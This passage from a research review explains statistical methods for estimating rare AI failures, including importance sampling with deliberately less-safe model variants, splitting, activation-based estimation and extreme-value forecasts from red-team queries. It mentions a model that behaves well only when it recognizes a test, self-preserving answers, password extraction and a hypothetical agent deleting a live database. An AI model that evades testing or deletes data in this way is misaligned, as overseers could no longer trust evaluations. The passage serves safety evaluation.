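4. Pick the combination with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities, and use it for all the requests.

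The method can learn only from failures that occur in step 1. If none occur, the sum is zero for every candidate, so the method cannot rank them. If only mode A appears, the method will favour a proposal that makes mode A common, which is how a tester could end up with the misleading proposal above.

### How well the estimates held up

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models as before. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. For all five models, the settings found with the cross-entropy method gave a lower error than the fixed strengths they tried for comparison.

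The method also worked for two failures that ordinary questions can cause, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). These tests used two models and 20 leading questions for each failure. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

These comparisons provide little evidence about risks far below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to measure them. Even at 10⁻⁴, the reference estimate is rough because only one failure is expected in 10,000 responses, though agreement across many requests is reassuring. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one wording of a request to Phi-4 has not been checked against ordinary responses in this way. It could be correct, but a proposal that missed the main kind of failure would also produce a very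 low estimate.

The evidence is better for high estimates. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 ordinary responses to it. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The estimates therefore identify dangerous wordings well, which helps testers decide where to look.

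### Learning a proposal

Yang and colleagues wanted to measure failures so rare that a tester has no examples to start from. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a small change to the model's learned parameters and uses the changed model as the proposal.

Training needs a signal long before the first failure appears, so Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly with the model's weights and tends to rise as failure becomes more likely. If the failure is producing a certain word, the surrogate can be that word's log-probability averaged across steps. This gives useful feedback even when no response contains the word.

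In each training round, they draw 128 responses from the current proposal and adjust it to raise the surrogate. A penalty limits how far each next-token distribution can depart from the original model's. The ESS controls the strength of this penalty, which increases if the importance weights become too uneven. After 300 rounds, they freeze the proposal, draw fresh responses and apply the usual estimator. The surrogate affects only the choice of proposal, and they still count failures using the original definition.

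A surrogate that misses some failures is much more harmful than one that also rewards safe responses. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. If the surrogate rewards any destructive delete command, the sample will also include more attempts made without the permissions. This wastes some responses, but the tester scores them as safe. If the surrogate omits one route to the deletion, that route can be almost absent from the sample, and the penalty cannot restore it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the ESS as rough feedback during training, not as proof of coverage.

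### Tests down to one in a billion

To check estimates of very rare events, Yang and colleagues needed reference probabilities that did not depend on counting. They mostly used events in which a chosen token appears somewhere in the response. They ran the original model normally and added up the probability of the token at each step until it first appeared. Every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. With about a million responses, the relative standard error was 1.32% for an event with a probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁹. Counting would take about 10¹¹ responses to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

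The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Of the events, 246 involved a single token, 63 involved a profanity score above a threshold and ten involved three tokens. Responses were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long.

The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small. The requirement is that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column is the compute used by ordinary sampling divided by the total compute used by Iterative Unalignment, including training.

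| Event | Probability | Ordinary responses | Responses after training | Gain in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in a set order, in 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common tokens in a set order, in 10 | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

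For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain was above 800 at every response length and accuracy requirement shown. In the top row, this reduces computing time from 25 days to about 37 minutes. Training is wasteful when the event is common. In the bottom row, ordinary sampling would need only about 1/59 as much computing.

The gains were much smaller for events with three tokens. When the tokens can come in any order, the proposal has to cover six orders, and a proposal that favours one of them leaves the others with large weights. Real failures such as destroying a database can happen in many more ways, so I don't expect an 800-fold gain to carry over.

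Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also a loose requirement. It would be enough to show that a risk near 10⁻⁹ is not 10⁻⁶, but not that an update had halved the risk. Tighter requirements need more responses under either method, and the ratio between the numbers of responses the two methods need generally shrinks.

Yang and colleagues also tried using the classical cross-entropy method to train the same kind of weight change. For three events with probabilities from 6 × 10⁻⁴ down to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the method raised each event's frequency less than tenfold. A version without importance weights concentrated on the few responses it had already seen and severely underestimated the risk. Yang and colleagues did not run Angell and colleagues' method, because it requires examples of the failure.

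### What each method requires

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its weights, to shift activations | Its weights, to train a changed copy |
| Examples of failure | Examples of the behaviour to build the variant, and failures to choose its settings | None |
| Signal for finding failures | The judge's verdicts | A differentiable surrogate |
| Preparation | One set of settings for all requests | Separate training for each event |
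| Failures tested | Harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination | Chosen tokens, profanity scores |
| Rarest probabilities checked | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read responses therefore cannot use either method, though a developer or a government institute with full access could. For harmful answers, where examples are easy to collect, the less safe variant is the simpler choice. If an evaluator has never seen the failure, a surrogate offers a way to start, but someone has to devise one that covers every important way the failure can happen. Yang and colleagues have so far demonstrated the surrogate approach only where the surrogate follows almost directly from the definition of the event.

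Both methods also hold the prompt fixed, so the tester has to repeat the estimate for many prompts to get a failure rate. Angell and colleagues use such a set of estimates to forecast the risk on unseen requests. A tester can instead apply importance sampling to the inputs, as DNV does with driving conditions. But Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that, in small language models, this approach often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

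### Why long agent runs are harder

The weight of a response is the product of a ratio for each token:

w(x) = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [p(x₂ | x₁)/q(x₂ | x₁)] × … × [p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})/q(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})]

Small differences multiply. Suppose that every response from the proposal is a failure, but its failures differ slightly in wording from the original model's. At each step there are two equally harmful continuations. The original model, when it fails, picks the first one 60% of the time, and the proposal picks it 50% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.02 per token. Chatterjee and Diaconis' rule gives the approximate number of responses needed:

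| Tokens in the response | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 500 | 24,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 × 10⁴³ |

Real models assign nearly the same probability to many tokens, so the growth need not be this fast. Yang and colleagues tested single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. After training, they needed an average of 349 responses when each response was 10 tokens long, 255 at 30 tokens and 1,103 at 50. They suggest that penalizing every step may have kept the weights under control. But 50 tokens is only a few sentences, and a coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it issues a command that deletes a database.

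Only the tokens the model writes contribute factors to the product. A long prompt adds none, and neither do replies from a user or a software tool if the tester generates them in the same way for both models. Angell and colleagues use this to give a formula for conversations, though they tested only single responses from models that do not reason before answering.

Switching between models can also shorten the product, because the weight depends only on the tokens that the variant writes. In a single answer, the variant can write the opening and the original model can write the rest. In an agent's run, the decisive step may come near the end, so the variant would have to start writing partway through, and the tester would have to know roughly when.

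## Can rare failures be reached in stages or read from a model's internals?

Importance sampling works poorly on long responses because it has to correct for every token that the substitute model writes. Splitting needs no such correction because the original model writes every token. The tester pauses the responses partway through, copies the ones closest to a failure, and continues from the copies.

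### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Suppose an office assistant deletes live data once in a million attempts at a clear-out request, always through the same six steps. It opens the database tool, connects to the live server, writes a delete command, leaves out the condition that limits the command to test records, skips the backup, and confirms. If each step follows the one before it a tenth of the time, then

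P(deletion) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 6, given step 5) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach step 1. The tester copies each of those about ten times and continues all 1,000 copies with fresh random draws until they reach step 2 or finish without reaching it. The tester then repeats the process for the remaining steps. The estimate is the product of the six observed shares of runs that reached the next step. If these were 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, the estimate would be 0.95 × 10⁻⁶.

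Each share has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over six stages, the combined relative variance is about 0.055, a relative error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million responses to be as precise, while the tester ran 6,000 partial ones.

That figure is for ideal splitting, in which the 1,000 runs at the start of each stage are independent draws from all the runs that could have reached that stage. In practice, they are copies of about 100 survivors, and by the last stage most may descend from a few of the original runs. If the assistant's first sentence largely determines whether it will skip the backup, the copies tend to have the same outcome and the true error is larger.

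The tester also has to choose the right steps. If the assistant can also destroy the data by overwriting it with an old backup, the product of the step probabilities leaves that out. If one step had a probability of 1 in 10,000, there would be a 90% chance that none of the thousand runs reached it, and the estimate would be zero. So the tester needs a fairly good idea of how the failure develops before ever seeing one.

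### Weighted Ensemble sampling

A variant called Weighted Ensemble sampling does without fixed steps. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins come together, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text:

1. Start N responses to the same prompt and give each a weight of 1/N.
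2. Run the original model to extend every response to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups that seem to have similar prospects of ending in failure.
4. Within each group, draw a new set of partial responses at random in proportion to their weights, so that some get copied and others disappear. Divide the group's total weight equally among the new set.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that the judge counts as failures.

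Suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial responses look ordinary and ten look alarming, so the groups have total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If the tester gives each group 500 places, each ordinary response gets a weight of 0.00198 and each alarming one a weight of 0.00002. If five of the alarming responses and none of the ordinary ones then fail, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.00002, or 10⁻⁴.

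Redrawing leaves each partial response with the same weight on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a random one. The estimate also includes failures that nobody foresaw, because the judge evaluates every finished response. But the grouping determines how much the estimate varies. In the example, a failure that starts out looking ordinary becomes harder to observe, because the ordinary group now has 500 places instead of 990.

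Early in a response, there is little text for the judge to score, so Liu and colleagues first group partial responses with similar activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. At a later checkpoint, they switch to grouping by the judge's score.

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. A story counted as a failure if an automatic classifier scored its toxicity above a threshold. The table gives results for one story opening, with 14,336 samples per run. An efficiency of 2 means ordinary sampling would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

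| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |

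(Liu and colleagues give no efficiency for importance sampling. The 0.62 comes from applying their formula to the spread between runs.)

The best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the other two were worse than ordinary sampling. Ideal splitting with steps of one in ten would be several hundred times as efficient at this probability, so most of the theoretical gain depends on a better measure of progress than was available here. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of a single run was 1.6 times the probability.

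Liu and colleagues emphasize that the method's average estimate came within 4.2% of the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. This agreement is partly luck, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in roughly a million and has a relative error of 28%.

They also tried harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per request. In the three categories they highlight, Weighted Ensemble estimates differed from the reference by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for importance sampling. But these failures were not very rare. The first two had probabilities of about 3% and 4%, and 1,024 ordinary responses would have given estimates at least as steady. Weighted Ensemble had a clear advantage over ordinary sampling only for the third, which had a probability of 0.25%.

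Weighted Ensemble does better than importance sampling when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures, then reused the samples they already had. At the lowest threshold, importance sampling estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. Most Weighted Ensemble estimates were within about 2%. Evaluators revise what they count as harmful, so reusing samples this way could avoid much retesting.

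An outside tester could use the score-only version without access to activations, as long as the developer's service can continue a response from any point. Splitting also seems well suited to agents, which already work in steps. But to copy an agent halfway through a task, the tester would also have to copy its files and databases. Liu and colleagues tested splitting only on written responses.

### Rare inputs instead of rare responses

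Weighted Ensemble sampling repeats a fixed prompt, so it will not reveal a failure that happens every time but only on a rare input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out a version of the problem for rare inputs, which they call low-probability estimation. Their model always outputs the token with the highest score, so the only chance is in which prompt arrives. For an input distribution D and a target token t, the tester wants

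P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

The experiments used small transformers (the usual design for language models) and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. About 4.3 billion prompts were run through each model to get reference values, but each estimation method was limited to 65,536 calls to the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling would miss an event of probability 10⁻⁵ more often than not.

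Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling over prompts. One treats each position in the prompt separately and raises the probability of tokens that should increase the target token's score. The other moves from prompt to prompt by small random changes and favours prompts on which the target token scores higher. Both have to find prompts that trigger the target token.

Quadratic logit decomposition estimates how often a model would output a rare target token. The tester runs n prompts and records the activations just before the model scores its possible next tokens. After rescaling the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, the tester splits each one into a part that most directly affects the target token's score and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The estimate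 is the share of these for which the target token would score highest.

The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, and removing the correlation between them does not guarantee independence. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X and X² are uncorrelated, yet X determines X². Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large for one prompt in 1,000. Quadratic logit decomposition would estimate the probability at about 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 10⁻³ if the same prompts make both parts large, and zero if no prompt makes both large.

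In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling performed best, quadratic logit decomposition came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. Later tests have not reproduced this ranking.

### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu returned to the same benchmark with a form of splitting. Splitting needs small changes that lead gradually towards the failure, but changing one word of a prompt can change the output abruptly, so they split on activations, which vary smoothly.

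The method measures progress by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target wins when this margin reaches zero. The method starts with a population of activations, sets a threshold based on their margins, discards the activations below it and copies the rest. Each copy then takes small random steps that tend to keep it typical of the input distribution, and the method rejects any step that takes the copy back below the threshold. It repeats this process with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies together the shares of activations that survived at each level.

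The random steps require a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve. In their tuning runs, a bell curve typically gave about five times the error. Their formula still assumes that the rescaled coordinates are independent, though a tester can now inspect and replace that assumption. They traced some severe underestimates to the fitted distribution. The search can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

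They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on 256 tokens for each of eight input distributions. The tokens' true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

- Importance sampling over prompts often gave zero for the rarest tokens.
- Quadratic logit decomposition gave no zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.
- Activation-space splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

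### When an underestimate costs more

Which of these methods is best depends on how one scores the errors. Squared error is useless here because a method that always returned zero would look excellent. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on relative error but is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. A tester facing a real rare failure would not know those probabilities, and the adjustment may have made the methods that often returned zero look better than they are.

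Parulekar and Liu's alternative gives zero a large but finite penalty. For a true probability q and an estimate r, the penalty is

B(q, r) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to r

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at r = 0, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The rule is proper, meaning that the penalty is lowest for an honest estimate. Multiplying by q^(α−2) makes a tenfold error count about equally at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻⁹. Ignoring ε, the penalties are then:

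| Estimate | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

With α = 1.5, activation-space splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest penalty, because its estimates tend to be too high and the rule gives overestimates a small penalty.

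Underestimating a catastrophic risk is usually worse than overestimating it, but testers can't rely on the upward bias of quadratic logit decomposition for caution. That bias comes from a faulty assumption and may differ in size or direction in another model. A tester could instead take the less biased estimate and add an explicit safety margin. The margin would have to be wide, since the two methods' errors had a spread across tokens of between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten. Neither method gives an upper bound, and Parulekar and Liu describe theirs as a diagnostic rather than a certificate of safety. Nobody has yet shown that these results apply to large models, natural prompts or failures that take more than one token.

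### Estimating risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has the more ambitious aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. It argues that there are too many possible inputs to search. Even if a team of testers finds no failure, their search may have had a small chance of finding one, and that chance is worth estimating because users will keep trying new inputs. An estimate might even expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, if it occasionally fails to recognize one.

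Estimating a probability can be far easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but a random input gives that output with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The centre's example is a model that causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying these rates gives an estimated probability of catastrophe of 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability that small, but a tester could measure how often each feature is active with a few thousand inputs.

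Multiplying the probabilities again assumes independence. If one unusual phrase activates all 20 features, the true probability is 1%, and the estimate is too low by 38 powers of ten. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently, and their warning applies here too.

The centre gives a simpler case in which the assumption fails. The first layer of a network computes h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function that is "yes" for half of all inputs, and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't keep a record of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 50%.

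For this reason the centre called its layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, though it proposed the approach as a starting point. It also acknowledged that its early experiments had not beaten importance sampling.

A second difficulty is harder to fix. Suppose a function either never fails or fails on exactly one of N inputs, with even odds, and no feasible computation can tell which. A sensible estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N). But an estimate that must equal the exact failure rate over some set of real inputs can be above zero only if the set includes the failing input, which the tester cannot find. An estimator that instead allows combinations of activations that no input produces can be badly wrong on a network that checks its own activations for consistency. To avoid both problems, the centre suggests tracking summary properties of the activations, such as averages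 and correlations, without requiring them to be perfectly consistent.

### Progress on random networks

The centre's researchers have since made that idea work in one setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. From the known distribution of inputs, they calculate the approximate averages and correlations of the activations layer by layer, plus higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. They do this without running the network on any input.

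For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For a fixed depth and a strict enough accuracy target, this advantage provably grows in proportion to the network's width. It shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

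Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They changed the final step so that each output was 1 above a high threshold and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding the threshold. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, with a relative error below 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about six million samples to do the same. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

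The Alignment Research Center's programs often take longer to run than sampling, which *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of optimization. The serious limitation is that the method is for networks with random weights. Training strengthens particular combinations of activations, and a method that tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve can miss them. The center expects that an estimator for trained networks will need extra information about which combinations matter, updated as training proceeds, but how to supply that information is an open problem.

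Methods that analyse a model's structure are still far from working on leading language models, which have billions of parameters or more. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The centre says that matching random sampling on that model by analysing its structure would be a major research breakthrough.

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the centre, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the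 approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

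## Can a small test forecast the worst behaviour at deployment scale?

A small test can forecast the worst behaviour in a much larger deployment if the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern, but the test cannot confirm that the pattern continues. The tester records how likely the model is to fail on each query (the query risk), not just whether it fails. A thousand queries may produce no failures even though one has a query risk of 10⁻⁴ and another 10⁻⁹. How quickly the highest risks rise as more queries are tested is evidence about how the model would behave over a million queries.

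### The statistics of extremes

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the highest of n independent draws. If the rescaled distribution of that maximum converges as n grows, its limit must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. Roughly speaking, the Fréchet family describes quantities that occasionally take enormous values, and the Weibull family describes quantities with a hard upper limit. The Gumbel family covers many cases in between, where the probability of large values falls about exponentially.

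Jones and colleagues based their forecasting method on the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale β, the probability of exceeding a high value x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ (μ − x)/β, which is a straight line in x, so a tester who knows part of the line can extend it.

Query risk can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the risks themselves would soon give impossible values. The method therefore converts each query risk p to a score with no upper or lower limit:

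ψ = −log(−log p)

The argument for expecting a Gumbel tail here is an analogy with training. When developers train language models with more compute, the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The loss is a negative log-probability, and picking the riskiest of n queries is a little like optimizing for n steps. The analogy is a good reason to try a straight-line fit, but it doesn't prove that the fit is right.

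### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

The Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Measure the query risk of each of m test queries and convert it to a score ψ.
2. Rank the scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

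In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores range from about the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. Suppose the fitted line gives a risk of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. The following calculation uses natural logarithms to forecast the risk for the one-in-100,000 query.

- Scores. For p = 10⁻⁶, −log p is 13.82 and ψ is −2.626. For p = 10⁻⁴, they are 9.21 and −2.220.
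- Slope. As ψ rises by 0.405, log S falls from −4.605 to −6.908, so a = −2.303/0.405 = −5.68.
- Intercept. b = −4.605 − 5.68 × 2.626 = −19.52.
- Extension. For one query in 100,000, log S = −11.51, so ψ = (−11.51 + 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41.
- Conversion. p = exp(−e^1.41) = exp(−4.1), or about 1.7%.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor, here 13.82/9.21 = 1.5. If the risk is written as a power of ten, the exponent is also divided by 1.5.

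| One query in | Risk as a power of ten | Query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67) | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78) | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 10^(−1.19) | 6.5% |

A straight line through log p instead of ψ would have put the one-in-100,000 query at 100% and the one-in-a-million query at 10,000%.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the risk of the one-in-1,000 query were a third as high, the forecast would be 0.32%, and if it were three times as high, 6.1%. Fitting ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the highest scores in any sample vary a lot by chance. The forecast also depends on the assumed shape. A bell curve through the same two scores would give 0.7% instead of 1.7%.

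Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest query risk among n queries. In the example, this is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives about one query in 2.6 million.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response. For 100,000 queries in the example it is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk, because many queries with small risks add up.

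### The tests and their results

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on queries with known risks. They picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, all designed to draw out harmful information. They then split the queries at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

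Measuring so many query risks by repeated sampling would have cost too much, so they used three proxies for harmful output.

- A specific output. This is the probability that the model gives one chosen sentence containing harmful information. A single pass through the model is enough to compute it, but it misses the same information in any other wording.
- A keyword. This is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. It is just as cheap and usually higher, but it describes an attacker who can write the start of the model's response.
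- Useful instructions. This is the share of randomly drawn responses that contain the keyword anywhere. It comes closest to the real question but requires repeated sampling, and it could also count a response that mentions the word harmlessly.

For the office assistant, the first proxy might be the probability that it outputs one exact delete command. The second might be the probability that it outputs the live database's name, given the rest of the command.

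The main results use the first proxy. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to −log p, which is the same as fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The error is the average gap between the forecast and actual worst-query risk, measured in powers of ten.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all forecasts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error with 100 evaluation queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
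| Error with 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, so it gains little from a larger test. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the riskiest queries, and a larger test includes more extreme ones.

Forecasts that miss by a factor of 50 on average are a poor basis for approving a model, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer would not know in advance which forecasts were the accurate ones.

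The method did better on behaviour frequency, where the test used keyword probabilities and thresholds from 10% to 90%. Its error was about 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 evaluation queries, its error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

A smaller experiment used the third proxy, with 100 or 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 queries. The error in worst-query risk was 0.17, while reporting the highest risk in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47. This was an easier task, since a query's risk has to be around 1% to show up reliably in 100 responses.

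Jones and colleagues also tested a case without attackers. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives an assistant, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecast's error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what the model would do as an agent.

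None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times larger than its evaluation set. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, which is 2.5 million times as many as a 1,000-query evaluation set contains, and nobody has tested extrapolating the line that far.

### Forecasts that came out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the query risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose that example to show a large error, but the deployment set was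 only about eight times the size of the test set.

They trace the errors to three sources:

- Noise. The highest test scores vary by chance. With ten points and the usual estimate of S, this tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.
- Curvature. If the highest scores climb faster than the line, the forecast is too low. If they level off, it is too high.
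- A missing kind of query. If the test happens to contain none of the riskiest kind, the line describes only the others and the forecast is too low.

A distribution in the Gumbel family can still have a curved tail on a log scale. The normal distribution is in this family, but the logarithm of its tail bends steadily, and a test of realistic size may not reach the region where the bend is negligible. One simple check is to refit the line with more than ten points, which should improve the forecast if the tail is straight but can worsen it if the tail is curved.

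Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line fitted to a small test predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In their main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version of the fine-tuning, used for the toxic prompts, barely changed the model and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

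Training against a risk score could teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token, so a model could get a low score and still leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by drawing 8,064 longer responses from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. Training also requires a deployment-sized set of scored prompts, so the method helps most when a developer has to make many forecasts of the same kind.

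### Rewordings and unseen queries

Angell and colleagues estimated query risk by reweighting responses from a less safe variant of the model, then used those estimates to forecast risk on new queries. This avoids relying on a proxy that covers only one wording of a harmful answer.

Their queries came from the rewording experiment described earlier, in which Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. The results for one request, about spreading prejudice, show how much rewording can change the estimated risk.

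| Model | Query risk, original wording | Query risk, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

A tester who tried only the original wording would have judged the request almost harmless for two of the three models.

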